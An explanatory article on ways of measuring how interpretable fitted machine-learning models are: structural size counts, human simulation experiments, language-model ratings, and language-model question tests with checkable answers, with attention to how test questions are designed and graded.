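# Measuring the interpretability of fitted models with automated tests, simulated users and accuracy rankings

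## What it means to measure the interpretability of a fitted model

In machine learning, a model's interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what it does and why. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". People want interpretability when good predictions on past data are not enough to show that a model is safe to use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts the example of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that extra care away. An accuracy score on the old records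 would not reveal the problem, but a person who could read the model might notice it.

To measure the interpretability of a fitted model, researchers give a reader a written description of that particular model, ask questions about how it behaves, and count the correct answers. The reader can be a person, but since 2025–26 it has often been a language model, which makes it practical to score hundreds of models. Researchers have often judged whether a model is readable by its type, without testing it.

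### Fitted models, model classes and printed descriptions

A fitted model is a prediction rule whose parameters a learning procedure has already set from a particular dataset. The learning procedure itself is the model class. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, use a small regression example that shows the difference. They generate data from a known rule,

$$y = 3x_0 + 2x_1 + \varepsilon,$$

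where ε is random noise and a third input column (a "feature"), x₂, has no effect. Then they run ridge regression, which looks for the coefficients β that make the squared error small while paying a penalty for large coefficients:

$$\min_\beta \; \sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2.$$

Ridge regression is the model class. The fitted model is what comes out:

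```
y = 2.98*x0 + 1.97*x1 + 0.03*x2 + 0.01
```

A new sample of data would give slightly different numbers, and so another fitted model of the same class.

Another class turns the same data into a different kind of object. A decision tree of depth 2 divides the data twice in succession, each time by comparing one feature with a threshold, and predicts the average outcome of the group in which an input lands. If the features follow standard bell curves and the sample is large, the tree comes out close to this:

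```
if x0 <= 0:
    if x1 <= 0: predict -4.0
    else:       predict -0.8
else:
    if x1 <= 0: predict  0.8
    else:       predict  4.0
```

Both blocks are printed descriptions, the text that a fitted model outputs about itself. In the Python code of Singh and colleagues, every model class has a `fit` method that learns from data, a `predict` method that returns predictions, and a `__str__` method that returns the printed description. Whoever writes the class decides what `__str__` returns, and Python does not require that text to match what `predict` computes.

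For the input x₀ = 2, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the true rule gives 8, the ridge equation gives 7.94 and the tree gives 4.0. The tree's prediction takes two comparisons and no arithmetic to work out, but it is badly wrong. So the ease of working out a prediction and its accuracy need separate scores.

### The model families

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. Ridge regression and the lasso both produce linear models, and the lasso's penalty pushes some coefficients to exactly zero, which shortens the equation. A decision tree sends an input through a series of threshold comparisons to a leaf, which holds the prediction.

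Additive models replace each coefficient with a curve:

$$f(X) = \beta_0 + f_1(X_1) + \dots + f_p(X_p).$$

Each function f_j depends on one feature, so one plot per feature describes the whole model. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on additive models for survival analysis, calls a model "glass-box" if a collection of simple plots can describe it completely. A linear model is the special case in which every plot is a straight line. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model built from small trees. Training cycles through the features, adding trees that reduce the remaining error, and can also add terms for pairs of features that act together. *Explainable Boosting Machine*, a documentation page for the InterpretML software package, which provides EBMs, describes them as "completely interpretable".

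Rule-based models consist of if-then statements. *imodels* (Singh, Nasseri and colleagues, 2021), which presents a Python package of interpretable models, distinguishes rule sets, whose rules act independently, from rule lists, whose rules act in sequence.

Other models are black boxes, a term that Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies to a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or that is proprietary. A random forest fits the description because it averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. TabPFN is a neural network for tables. Singh and colleagues compare against version 2.5, which has 18 to 24 layers. Prior Labs, its developer, trained this version on artificial tables. Unlike the models above, it takes the training rows together with the new rows and returns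 predictions without learning a new set of coefficients that anyone could print. Grinsztajn, Sidhoum and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3*, have since extended the approach to tables with a million training rows.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three meanings of "understanding the model". One of them, simulatability, concerns the model as a whole. In his strict version, a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the prediction. For measurement, simulatability is how well a reader can predict what a model will do from its description.

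Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree can be described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns against relying too heavily on such explanations. For example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, but nobody can give a comparable guarantee in advance for modern neural networks. Lipton distinguishes all of these from post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the fact and may be useful without describing how the model works.

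Of these, simulatability suits a question-and-answer test best, because the examiner can run the model to get the correct answers, whereas a question about whether a coefficient feels intuitive has no answer key.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and sorts them by Lipton's senses. It places decision trees under simulatability, linear models and EBMs under decomposability, and k-nearest neighbours (which predicts from the most similar training rows) under algorithmic transparency. This seems a fair guide to where each class is usually strongest, but it assigns these properties to whole classes, and simulatability varies a great deal among models of the same class.

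### Why the name of the class does not settle it

Lipton argues that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A decision tree with 4 leaves and one with 500 would share a row in a table of "interpretable models", but the small tree contains 3 comparisons and the large one 499. How much harder the large tree is to read depends on the question. To find the prediction for one input, the reader follows a single path, which takes two comparisons in the small tree and about nine in the large one if both are balanced. Following the longer path is tedious but possible. To find out which inputs push the prediction above some level, the reader may have to go through all 500 leaves. Lipton allows for this difference by splitting simulatability into two subtypes, one based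 on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. In a linear model the two grow together, because every prediction uses every nonzero coefficient.

In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) turned additive models into text so that a language model could read them. They write that interpretable models have short textual descriptions, but the text of their own model of pneumonia deaths ran to 43,592 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). This was too long for the 32,000-token window of the version of GPT-4 they used, so they gave it one feature's curve at a time, the longest of which took 2,345 tokens. In Lipton's terms, the additive model was decomposable but not simulatable by GPT-4 in one go.

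In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much of the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and asked whether all the models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable. Counting leaves or coefficients partly answers that question within a class. It doesn't show how a tree with 20 leaves compares with an equation that has 20 coefficients, which is why Billa and colleagues decline to compare interpretability across classes.

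### Interpretable to whom

The same 43,592-token model would fit in the context windows of many newer language models, so whether it fits depends on the reader as well as the model. Bordt and colleagues also compared readers more directly by asking two language models to read single values off curves written out as text. GPT-4 got 64 of 75 right and GPT-3.5 got 3, although the researchers acknowledge that different prompting might have helped GPT-3.5.

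People also differ in their expertise and in how much time they have, as Doshi-Velez and Kim point out. A clinician at the bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may spend hours on one. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, add that people want different things from the same system. If a model scores loan applications, the applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, the lender wants to make sound decisions and may worry about applicants gaming the score, and a regulator wants to check past decisions. They expected humans to fill most of these roles in 2018, but noted that machines might increasingly take them over.

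Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, had already written the reader into the mathematics. They call the reader the "target model", M_T, and let it be a person, a linear regression or anything else that makes predictions or decisions. A procedure that passes information I to the target is δ-interpretable if the target's error e falls to at most δ times its earlier value:

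$$e_{M_T(I)} \le \delta \cdot e_{M_T}.$$

The definition applies in the same way whether the target is a model or a person. In one example, the target is a linear model of health-care costs with an error of 103.64%. Adding 19 diagnosis variables chosen by a selection procedure lowers the error to 95.83%, so δ = 0.925. In another, the target is an engineer at a chip factory. After reading a list of at most four rules, the engineer fixed a gas-flow problem and raised the yield from 80% to 81%, so δ = 0.95.

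δ measures whether the information helps the reader with a task. This differs from simulatability, because a reader can predict a useless model's outputs perfectly without being helped by it.

### Three levels of evaluation

How convincing a measurement is depends on who takes the test and what they have to do. Doshi-Velez and Kim set out three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation has real people do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the model's help. It gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task. In forward simulation, participants receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what must change in the input to produce a desired output. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces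 people with a formal proxy for interpretability, such as sparsity. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once human experiments have validated the class of models being evaluated.

A test in which a language model is the reader does not fit neatly into this scheme. Its tasks come from the human-grounded level, but no human takes part, so it is a proxy for human results that still needs validating. It is stronger evidence for claims about software agents, meaning language models that write and run code to carry out an analysis, because the test-taker then belongs to the population of interest. The main remaining limitation is that answering short questions differs from doing real analysis.

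### The procedure in five steps

Singh and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the National University of Singapore, published a study in May 2026 on models that AI agents can read. Existing interpretable models produce output for people, often as charts, which may be hard for an agent to parse. The researchers therefore had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite a model class, looking for versions that predict well and that agents can also read. This required a readability score that a computer could calculate for any family of models without human participants.

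The evaluator in their procedure is the language model that reads the printed description and answers the test questions. Stripped of detail, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Write questions about a model's behaviour whose answers a program can check, such as "What does this model predict for x₀ = 2, x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0?"
2. Fit each model class to the small artificial datasets behind the questions, and keep the printed descriptions.
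3. Give the evaluator one description and one question at a time, and mark each answer right or wrong, with some numerical tolerance. The share of right answers is the agent interpretability score.
4. Fit the same model classes to many other datasets, and rank them by their prediction error on rows left out of the fitting.
5. Compare the two scores, usually on a chart, and look for the models that no rival matches or beats on both while beating them on at least one (the Pareto front).

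Steps 2 and 4 use different data, so the two scores for "the same model" come from different fitted models of one class. This hardly matters for a tree capped at 8 leaves, because its description stays short on any dataset. But an EBM's description grows with the data, so a class that scores well on a small artificial table may be harder to read when fitted to a table with fifty columns.

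## Choosing a measure: model size, human tests or language-model tests

Singh and colleagues score readability by counting the questions a language model answers correctly, but researchers have used other measures for longer. A program can count the parts of a fitted model, or people can answer the questions. A language model can also rate a description instead of answering questions about it. The choice of measure affects how much testing costs, which models researchers can compare, and which kinds of difficulty the score reflects.

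### Counting the parts of a model

Structural counts require the fewest resources. The usual count is the number of leaves for a decision tree and the number of nonzero coefficients for a linear model. For a formula, it is often the number of nodes, with one node for every variable, number and operator. These counts are exact, and a learning procedure can be set to keep them low. However, Billa and colleagues, who use sparsity and tree size as proxies for interpretability, found that models optimised for sparse structure took significantly longer to train.

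Which family of models looks simpler depends on what one counts. The ridge equation in the previous section contains four numbers and the depth-2 tree contains seven (three thresholds and four predictions), but a single prediction takes three multiplications and three additions with the equation and only two comparisons with the tree. Only a test on readers could show which count matters more. Billa and colleagues therefore compare the families mainly on accuracy.

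Some researchers have tried to define a common unit anyway. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, present a method that imitates a neural-network controller with a short list of if-then rules, each containing its own linear equations. To compare these rules with ordinary decision trees and other rule-based models, they define the size of an ORCAID model M as

$$\|M\| = M_{\text{conds}} + M_{\text{Bools}} + M_{\text{regrs}}.$$

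The size is the number of nonzero coefficients in the conditions, plus the number of times the rules use a condition, plus the number of nonzero coefficients in the equations that choose the action. One example uses two rules to control a car that has to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. Its size is 5 + 6 + 5 = 16.

In the main experiment on the same task, the ORCAID models had an average size of 24 and the decision trees 185. But the trees had a maximum depth of 5, so each contained at most 31 comparisons and 32 predictions, or 63 parts. The formula gives a larger size because, for every leaf, it adds the number of features and the depth of the tree. Adding the depth each time counts a comparison near the top again for each leaf below it. ORCAID's models are still smaller if we count the trees' parts instead, but the ratio drops from nearly eight to less than three.

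In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) proposed counting the operations a model performs on a given input, which can be done for any model that runs as a program. They modified the prediction code to record every arithmetic and true-or-false operation. In a decision tree, each branching point takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the node is a leaf, and making the comparison. In their example, an input that ends at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one that ends at depth 10 takes 32, which fits the formula 3d + 2 for depth d.

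The count covers the steps a computer takes, which may not predict human effort. A person looking at a diagram of a tree, for example, can see at a glance which boxes are leaves. Slack and colleagues therefore tested the count on people.

### Testing people

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 participants through the online platform Prolific and paid them $3.50 each. Every participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that gives a yes-or-no answer) and a neural network with three hidden units, all fitted to artificial datasets with two, three or five features. Participants saw the tree as a diagram, and for the other two models they filled in a worksheet that led them through the arithmetic.

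The first task was to work out the model's answer for one input. The researchers then changed the input slightly and asked for the new answer, without giving participants blanks for redoing the calculation. They chose the inputs so that guessing would succeed half the time on each task. Of the participants, 930 passed an attention check and said they had fully tried, with these results:

| Model | Correct on original input | Correct on changed input | Correct on both |
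|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The trees did best on both tasks. On the changed input, the neural network's 54% was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. On the original input, logistic regression and the neural network did not differ significantly, which the researchers suggest may be because the two worksheets looked so similar. Layout may also have contributed to the trees' advantage, since only the trees were shown as diagrams.

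Participants took longer when the operation count was higher, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. The trees were the only models on which participants clearly became less accurate as the count rose. The logistic regressions and the neural networks covered smaller ranges of counts that did not overlap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more operations from that of a different kind of model. Operation count looks like a decent guide to how long a person will need, but a weaker guide to whether their answer will be right.

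Time was also the more sensitive measure for Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), who studied which kinds of complexity make a set of if-then rules hard to use in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote the rules by hand, about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on outside knowledge. Participants had to make a recommendation that fitted the rules, judge whether a given recommendation did, or decide whether changing one fact would alter the verdict. The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments, but kept only 367 of the 900 after excluding those who failed the practice questions and six who took more than five minutes over a question, so the results describe people who could already do the task.

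New concepts, such as a combination of conditions that recurs across the rules, slowed people most, by up to about 20 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds for longer rule sets. In the fitted regressions, each extra concept added about 6 seconds and each extra line about 1 second. Repeating the same terms had no significant effect. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when it was spelled out inside longer lines. A line count would not capture most of these differences, because it gives a new concept the same weight as any other line.

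None of these variations significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the difficulty showed up in response times instead. The agent interpretability score records only the share of correct answers, so a score of that kind would have shown no clear difference between these rule sets.

Being able to predict a model's output is also different from making good decisions with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four pre-registered experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or a black box. Everybody saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come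 from how the model was presented.

The researchers measured simulation error as |m − u_m|, where m is the model's prediction and u_m is the participant's guess at it. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients had the lowest error, as expected. People who saw all eight coefficients had the highest error, higher even than people who saw no coefficients. So showing people the whole model can make its predictions harder to guess, at least for laypeople who have just practised on ten examples.

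To measure how closely people followed the model, the researchers used |m − u_a|, the distance between the model's prediction m and the participant's own estimate u_a of the apartment's price. On typical apartments, this distance was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. In both cases, people would have done better on average by copying the model.

The last apartment in the test was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that coefficient corrected the prediction less than people with a black box did. The second experiment had the same result with prices scaled down to typical American levels. In the third, participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients then corrected its mistakes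 better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments essentially eliminated the difference between visible and hidden coefficients. The researchers think the coefficients took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment. A high simulation score is therefore poor evidence that people will catch a model's errors.

The studies described so far used models or rules that people could read directly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations of neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people's incomes as above or below $50,000. Theirs is the most carefully designed of the four studies for identifying where a correct answer comes from. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates, some of whom took part twice.

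In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the network's output on the same new inputs again, so any improvement should come from the explanations. The new inputs differed from the explained ones because many explanations reveal the prediction for the input they explain. The researchers also included equal numbers of cases where the network was right and wrong, so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true label. In a second test, participants saw the network's prediction for one input and predicted its output after that input was edited.

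The five explanation methods produced only two clear improvements. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a small linear model, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points from a baseline of 71%. A method that explains a prediction by showing a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 10 points from a baseline of 63%. Even these results are somewhat uncertain, because the tables contain twenty overlapping comparisons and about one in twenty would pass the 5% threshold by chance.

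Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system had reached its prediction. The ratings did not predict participants' accuracy. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The interval for the income data was almost the same, so a modest relationship is still possible. But participants gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of four kinds of explanation that produced no clear improvement in their predictions. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people's difficulty ratings largely followed their response times, although faster answers also meant better hourly pay.

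The main drawback of human tests is cost. Slack and colleagues paid participants about $3,500 to test twelve fitted models, or roughly $290 per model. At that rate, testing 300 models would cost about $87,500 before fees or staff time.

### Asking a language model for a rating

Language models make it easy to collect ratings of descriptions. They may also capture something that model size leaves out. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues argue that a thousand simple but arbitrary rules are not necessarily easier to explain than a few complex ones that correspond to physical situations. To judge this, they gave language models a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one.

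Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, did the same for MARICL, a system in which language models examine an existing model's errors and write short formulas to correct them. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) rated 40 of these corrections and 40 from each of four other methods. The raters saw each formula and an explanation in words, but not the name of the method. They scored each correction from 1 to 5 on readability, plausibility in the subject area, how specific the stated relationship was, and whether a practitioner could act on it.

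MARICL's corrections had an average readability rating of 4.3, and EBM's curves averaged 3.2. PySR, a program that searches for equations, was limited to formulas of at most 12 nodes, but these averaged only 1.9, so the ratings measure something other than size.

The researchers measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.71 for readability and 0.68 for specificity, just above 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. It was below that minimum for plausibility (0.63) and actionability (0.61). Part of the agreement probably comes from easy cases, since the pool included neural-network corrections that averaged 1.4 for readability.

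Two non-experts in the subject areas then rated 230 items without knowing which method had produced them. Their average scores were within 0.3 of the judges' on every criterion, and they agreed with the judges on 85% of pairwise preferences. This is fairly good evidence that the language models can stand in for the opinions of non-experts. The ratings didn't test whether those people could have used the formulas.

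Rezaei and Krishnan also shuffled the names of the chemicals in a dataset on protein production, so that a column labelled with one chemical held the measurements of another. In one run, MARICL described a synergy between NAD and spermidine when the columns held folinic acid and HEPES. The judges' average rating for plausibility fell from 3.9 to 2.4, but readability stayed at 4.2, so a high readability rating does not rule out an explanation that describes the wrong chemistry. On a larger set of 100 such corrections, the two human raters flagged 80 as inconsistent with the true chemicals, while the individual judges flagged between 55 and 69.

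Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used a longer rubric to evaluate ORCAID, asking six language models to score pairs of controllers on 15 questions and then name a winner. ORCAID won every verdict against decision trees in seven of nine control tasks and split the verdicts evenly in the other two. Against Cubist, another rule-learning method, it won every verdict in eight tasks and tied in one. The researchers report the spread of the scores but no agreement coefficient, and they leave the comparison with human judgments to future work. ORCAID was "Model A" in both comparisons, so any tendency to favour the first model would have helped it.

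Several of the 15 questions come close to asking about size again, such as whether there are too many parameters or too many regions. In the researchers' pendulum example, the judges compared four rules with a tree whose printout ran to more than 200 lines, so it would have been surprising if they had preferred the tree on those questions.

Other questions are about behaviour that a program could check, such as whether the controller's actions change smoothly from one region to the next. The judges answered them by reading the text, without running either controller. One judge called ORCAID's policy for the pendulum "coherent and robust". That may well be true, but running the controller on slightly different inputs would have tested it directly.

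### Asking a language model questions with checkable answers

This is the approach of Singh and colleagues. The difference from a rating is easiest to see with a faulty description. Suppose that the code behind the ridge equation prints the second coefficient with the wrong sign:

```
y = 2.98*x0 - 1.97*x1 + 0.03*x2 + 0.01
```

The equation is as short and tidy as before, so a judge has no reason to rate it less readable. But for x₀ = 2, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, a reader who follows it will answer 4.00, while the model predicts 7.94, so the score goes down. The question tests whether the reader can use the description to reach a correct conclusion about the model, whereas a rating only measures the impression it makes. The findings of Hase and Bansal suggest that people's ratings of a description may not match how well they can use it, and there is little reason to assume that the two always match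 for language models.

Numerical questions don't test whether a formula makes chemical sense. With the chemical names shuffled, a formula still gives the right predictions as long as the input uses the same wrong names. An evaluator could therefore answer every numerical question about it correctly without noticing the error. The plausibility ratings did reflect the error, so ratings remain useful for judging qualities that have no answer key, such as whether a relationship fits what experts know.

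The same questions can be asked about a tree, an equation or a set of curves, because they concern what the model does and not how it is built. This makes the results comparable across model families, unlike structural counts. But the comparison isn't neutral, because a large model, like the 500-leaf tree in the previous section, can be manageable for single predictions and hard to use for questions about many inputs. Whoever writes the questions therefore decides which kind of understanding counts.

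The controls in the human experiments apply here too. A description shouldn't state the answer to the question, and the examiner needs to know how often the evaluator would be right without the description. Accuracy alone may also fail to show how much effort the answers took, as it did for Lage and colleagues.

The method is attractive despite these drawbacks because it is cheap. Rezaei and Krishnan estimate that a call to GPT-4o with 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs $0.0325. At that rate, 100 questions about one model would cost $3.25, and doing the same for 300 models would cost $975, roughly a ninetieth of the estimate for human participants.

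| Measure | Cost | Comparison across model families | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural count | Almost nothing | Depends heavily on the choice of unit | Whether the parts make sense to a reader |
| Human simulation test | About $290 per model in the study by Slack and colleagues | Possible with the same tasks and similar layouts | Whether readers notice the model's mistakes |
| Language-model rating | A few calls per model | Possible, but judges may favour a style or a position | Descriptions that read well but are wrong |
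| Language-model questions | One call per question | Possible with the same questions, though their mix affects the ranking | Human effort, and whether the content is plausible |

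## Writing the test questions

Each test in Singh and colleagues' suite combines a small artificial dataset, a question about the model fitted to it, and a rule for marking the answer. A careless choice in any of these can make a readable model fail or an unreadable one pass.

### One test from start to finish

The examiner begins by generating data from a known function, such as the rule y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ + ε from the first section, in which x₂ has no effect. The examiner then knows the true relationship, and column names like x₀ give the evaluator nothing to recognise. Rezaei and Krishnan took the same precaution when they tested MARICL on artificial data. In their regression example, x₁ and x₃ have straight-line effects, x₄ acts through a curve that levels off, and x₂ and x₅ act together through the term 2σ(3x₂x₅), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. A sixth feature has no effect. The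 researchers told the language model only that the meanings of the features were unknown. All eight corrections that the system kept contained both curved terms and none used the sixth feature, which is hard to attribute to scientific knowledge from the model's training. In one run, the system wrote the term with x₂ and x₅ as tanh(1.5x₂x₅). This differs from the true term only by a constant, because 2σ(3u) = 1 + tanh(1.5u), but a grader that compared the two formulas as text would have marked it wrong, a problem the examiner can avoid by asking for numbers.

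Next, the model class learns from the data. Ridge regression produces the familiar equation:

```
y = 2.98*x0 + 1.97*x1 + 0.03*x2 + 0.01
```

The model's `__str__` method prints the fitted equation and a few details, such as the strength of the penalty. The evaluator receives this text and one question, for example "What does this model predict for x₀ = 2, x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0?" A careful evaluator would calculate 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. The grader compares the evaluator's answer with the correct one and records a pass if the difference is within a small tolerance, or a fail otherwise.

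A counterfactual question runs the other way. "If x₁ and x₂ are both 0, what value of x₀ makes the model predict 7.46?" The reader has to solve the equation for x₀:

$$x_0 = \frac{7.46 - 0.01}{2.98} = 2.5.$$

The question has to fix x₁ and x₂, because otherwise many combinations of inputs would reach the target. The examiner also has to run the fitted model before writing the question to check that it can produce the target value. The depth-2 tree from the first section never predicts more than 4.0, so for that tree the question about 7.46 has no answer. If the target is 0.8, every positive x₀ is correct. The safest way to mark such a question is to put the reader's x₀ into the model and check whether the prediction is near the target.

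In an example from Singh and colleagues, the evaluator answers three questions about a ridge model correctly but gets a fourth, counterfactual question wrong. They point out that the equation contains the necessary information but the reader has to invert it, whereas a tree shows its possible predictions in its leaves.

### The six kinds of question

The full suite has 200 tests in six categories. The tests use different datasets, so a model class must be fitted to many small tables to get one score. Most examples below use the ridge equation to illustrate a category.

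| Category | Tests | Development / held-out | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | 6 / 26 | Which feature matters most? | x₀ |
| Point simulation | 43 | 17 / 26 | What is the prediction for (2, 0, 0)? | 5.97 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | 6 / 26 | How does the prediction change if x₀ rises by 1? | +2.98 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | 2 / 26 | Which x₀ gives 7.46 if x₁ = x₂ = 0? | 2.5 |
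| Structural understanding | 28 | 2 / 26 | Does a prediction take ten operations or fewer? | Yes (six) |
| Complex function simulation | 37 | 10 / 27 | For a model that has learned y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ + 1.5x₀x₁, what is the prediction at (1, 1)? | 6.5 |

The 43 development tests guided the coding agent while it redesigned the models. The researchers then used the other 157 to check whether the printed descriptions were also enough to answer questions the agent had not been working towards.

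The split between development and held-out tests was probably not random, although Singh and colleagues call it that. The held-out set contains 26 or 27 tests from every category, while the development set contains 17 on point simulation and only two on counterfactuals. A random split would almost never leave one set so even across categories when the other is so uneven. Singh and colleagues may well have written the held-out tests separately, since they describe them elsewhere as new.

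The different mix of categories has little effect on the average. The mean pass rate across the development tests is about 64%, and giving the categories their held-out weights would raise it to about 67%. The mix matters more for judging what a particular model is good at. There are two development tests on counterfactuals, so a model can only score 0%, 50% or 100% in that category.

### Which questions are hard

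Singh and colleagues report the models' pass rate on each development test and each small group of held-out tests. These rates pool the standard models with the much larger number that the coding agent designed. The agent was trying to raise the development score, so the development rates probably make those tests look easier than they would be for an ordinary set of models.

Questions about feature importance were the easiest. The evaluator correctly named the most important feature for 97% of models and the feature that dominated a particular prediction for 100%. In a linear equation, this only requires comparing the coefficients, or the coefficients multiplied by the inputs. Predicting the output of a model with twelve active features had a pass rate of 24%. When such a model is written as an equation, the prediction takes twelve multiplications and twelve additions, and a single error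 makes the answer wrong. The pass rate was 25% for finding the input that reaches a target and 13% for comparing two complicated inputs, the lowest in the development set.

The other results don't fit very well with the idea that longer calculations are harder. The number of features in the data is evidently a poor guide to difficulty on its own. Development questions about data with fifteen features, only three of which mattered, had a pass rate of 23%, about the same as the questions with twelve active features. In the held-out set, the pass rate was 90% for predictions with seven to nine active features, but 29% for predictions on linear data with only two to four features. Singh and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

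The type of function is not a reliable guide either:

| Function behind the data | Development | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 59% | 92% |
| Sine wave | 46% | 89% |
| Exponential decay | 48% | 25% |
| Friedman-1 (a standard benchmark with a sine, a square and linear terms) | 63% | 22% |

Part of the reason may be the choice of inputs. If a question sets x₁ = 0 in a model containing 2 sin(x₁), the sine term vanishes, and the reader can get the right answer without understanding it. An example from *FIND* (2023), a benchmark for automatic descriptions of functions, shows how easily this can happen. The function is

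$$f(x) = -4.5\tanh\!\Big(\frac{2\pi}{5.9}(x-5.7)\Big) + 5.2.$$

The function is close to 9.7 on the left and close to 0.7 on the right, with a smooth drop around x = 5.7. In the example, a GPT-4 agent tries the function at the integers from −50 to 50 to find where the change happens. A crude two-value description, 9.7 below 5.7 and 0.7 above it, would be within 0.1 of the function at 97 of those 101 integers. Only the values at 4, 5, 6 and 7 would show that the drop is gradual. If an examiner picked test inputs evenly from that range, the crude description would score as well as the exact one on nearly all the questions.

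### Wording and the placement of the answer

Some of the tests in the suite of Singh and colleagues ask almost the same thing in different words. Four of them ask for the value of a feature at which the prediction reaches a given level:

| Set and category | What the test asks for | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Development, counterfactual | The input that produces a target output | 25% |
| Held-out, counterfactual | The feature value that attains a target, on linear data | 64% |
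| Held-out, structural | The threshold of a feature for a specified prediction level | 71% |
| Held-out, sensitivity | The point at which the prediction crosses a target | 81% |

On the ridge equation, each of the four would require only one subtraction and one division. The wording, datasets and target values all differ, so the table can't show how much each contributes. But it suggests that the 25% reflects that test more than counterfactual reasoning in general.

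The direction of a change causes similar trouble. Held-out questions about the signed effect of a one-unit change had a pass rate of 88%, but only 33% when the question described the change as a decrease. When asked "By how much does the prediction decrease if x₀ falls by 1?", one reader answers 2.98 because the question already contains the word "decrease", and another answers −2.98 because the change is negative. Both have understood the model, but the grader will fail one of them. Asking for the new prediction minus the old one removes the ambiguity.

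Questions about maxima need similar care. The ridge equation has no highest prediction unless the question limits the range of x₀, because a larger x₀ always gives a larger output. The pass rate was 33% on held-out questions that asked which value of a feature maximises the prediction.

The evaluator's performance dropped most on identifying features with negligible effect. It identified them for 87% of models in the development set. On the held-out tests, it named all of them for 44% of models, and when there was a single inert feature to identify, it succeeded for only 7%.

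One possible cause is that some descriptions state the answer and others omit it. Singh and colleagues print two of the agent's designs after fitting them to the same data, in which x₃ is irrelevant. The HingeEBM description ends with a line listing x₃ as a feature with a zero coefficient, so the reader only has to copy the answer. The SmoothAdditiveGAM description never mentions x₃, so a reader who doesn't know that the data had four columns can't name the missing one. Listing all the features in the question would make the two descriptions easier to compare.

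Even so, a 7% pass rate is suspiciously low. Guessing a feature at random would be right more often on any dataset with fewer than fourteen features. When a pass rate is lower than guessing would give, the examiner should check the wording and the answer key before drawing conclusions about the models.

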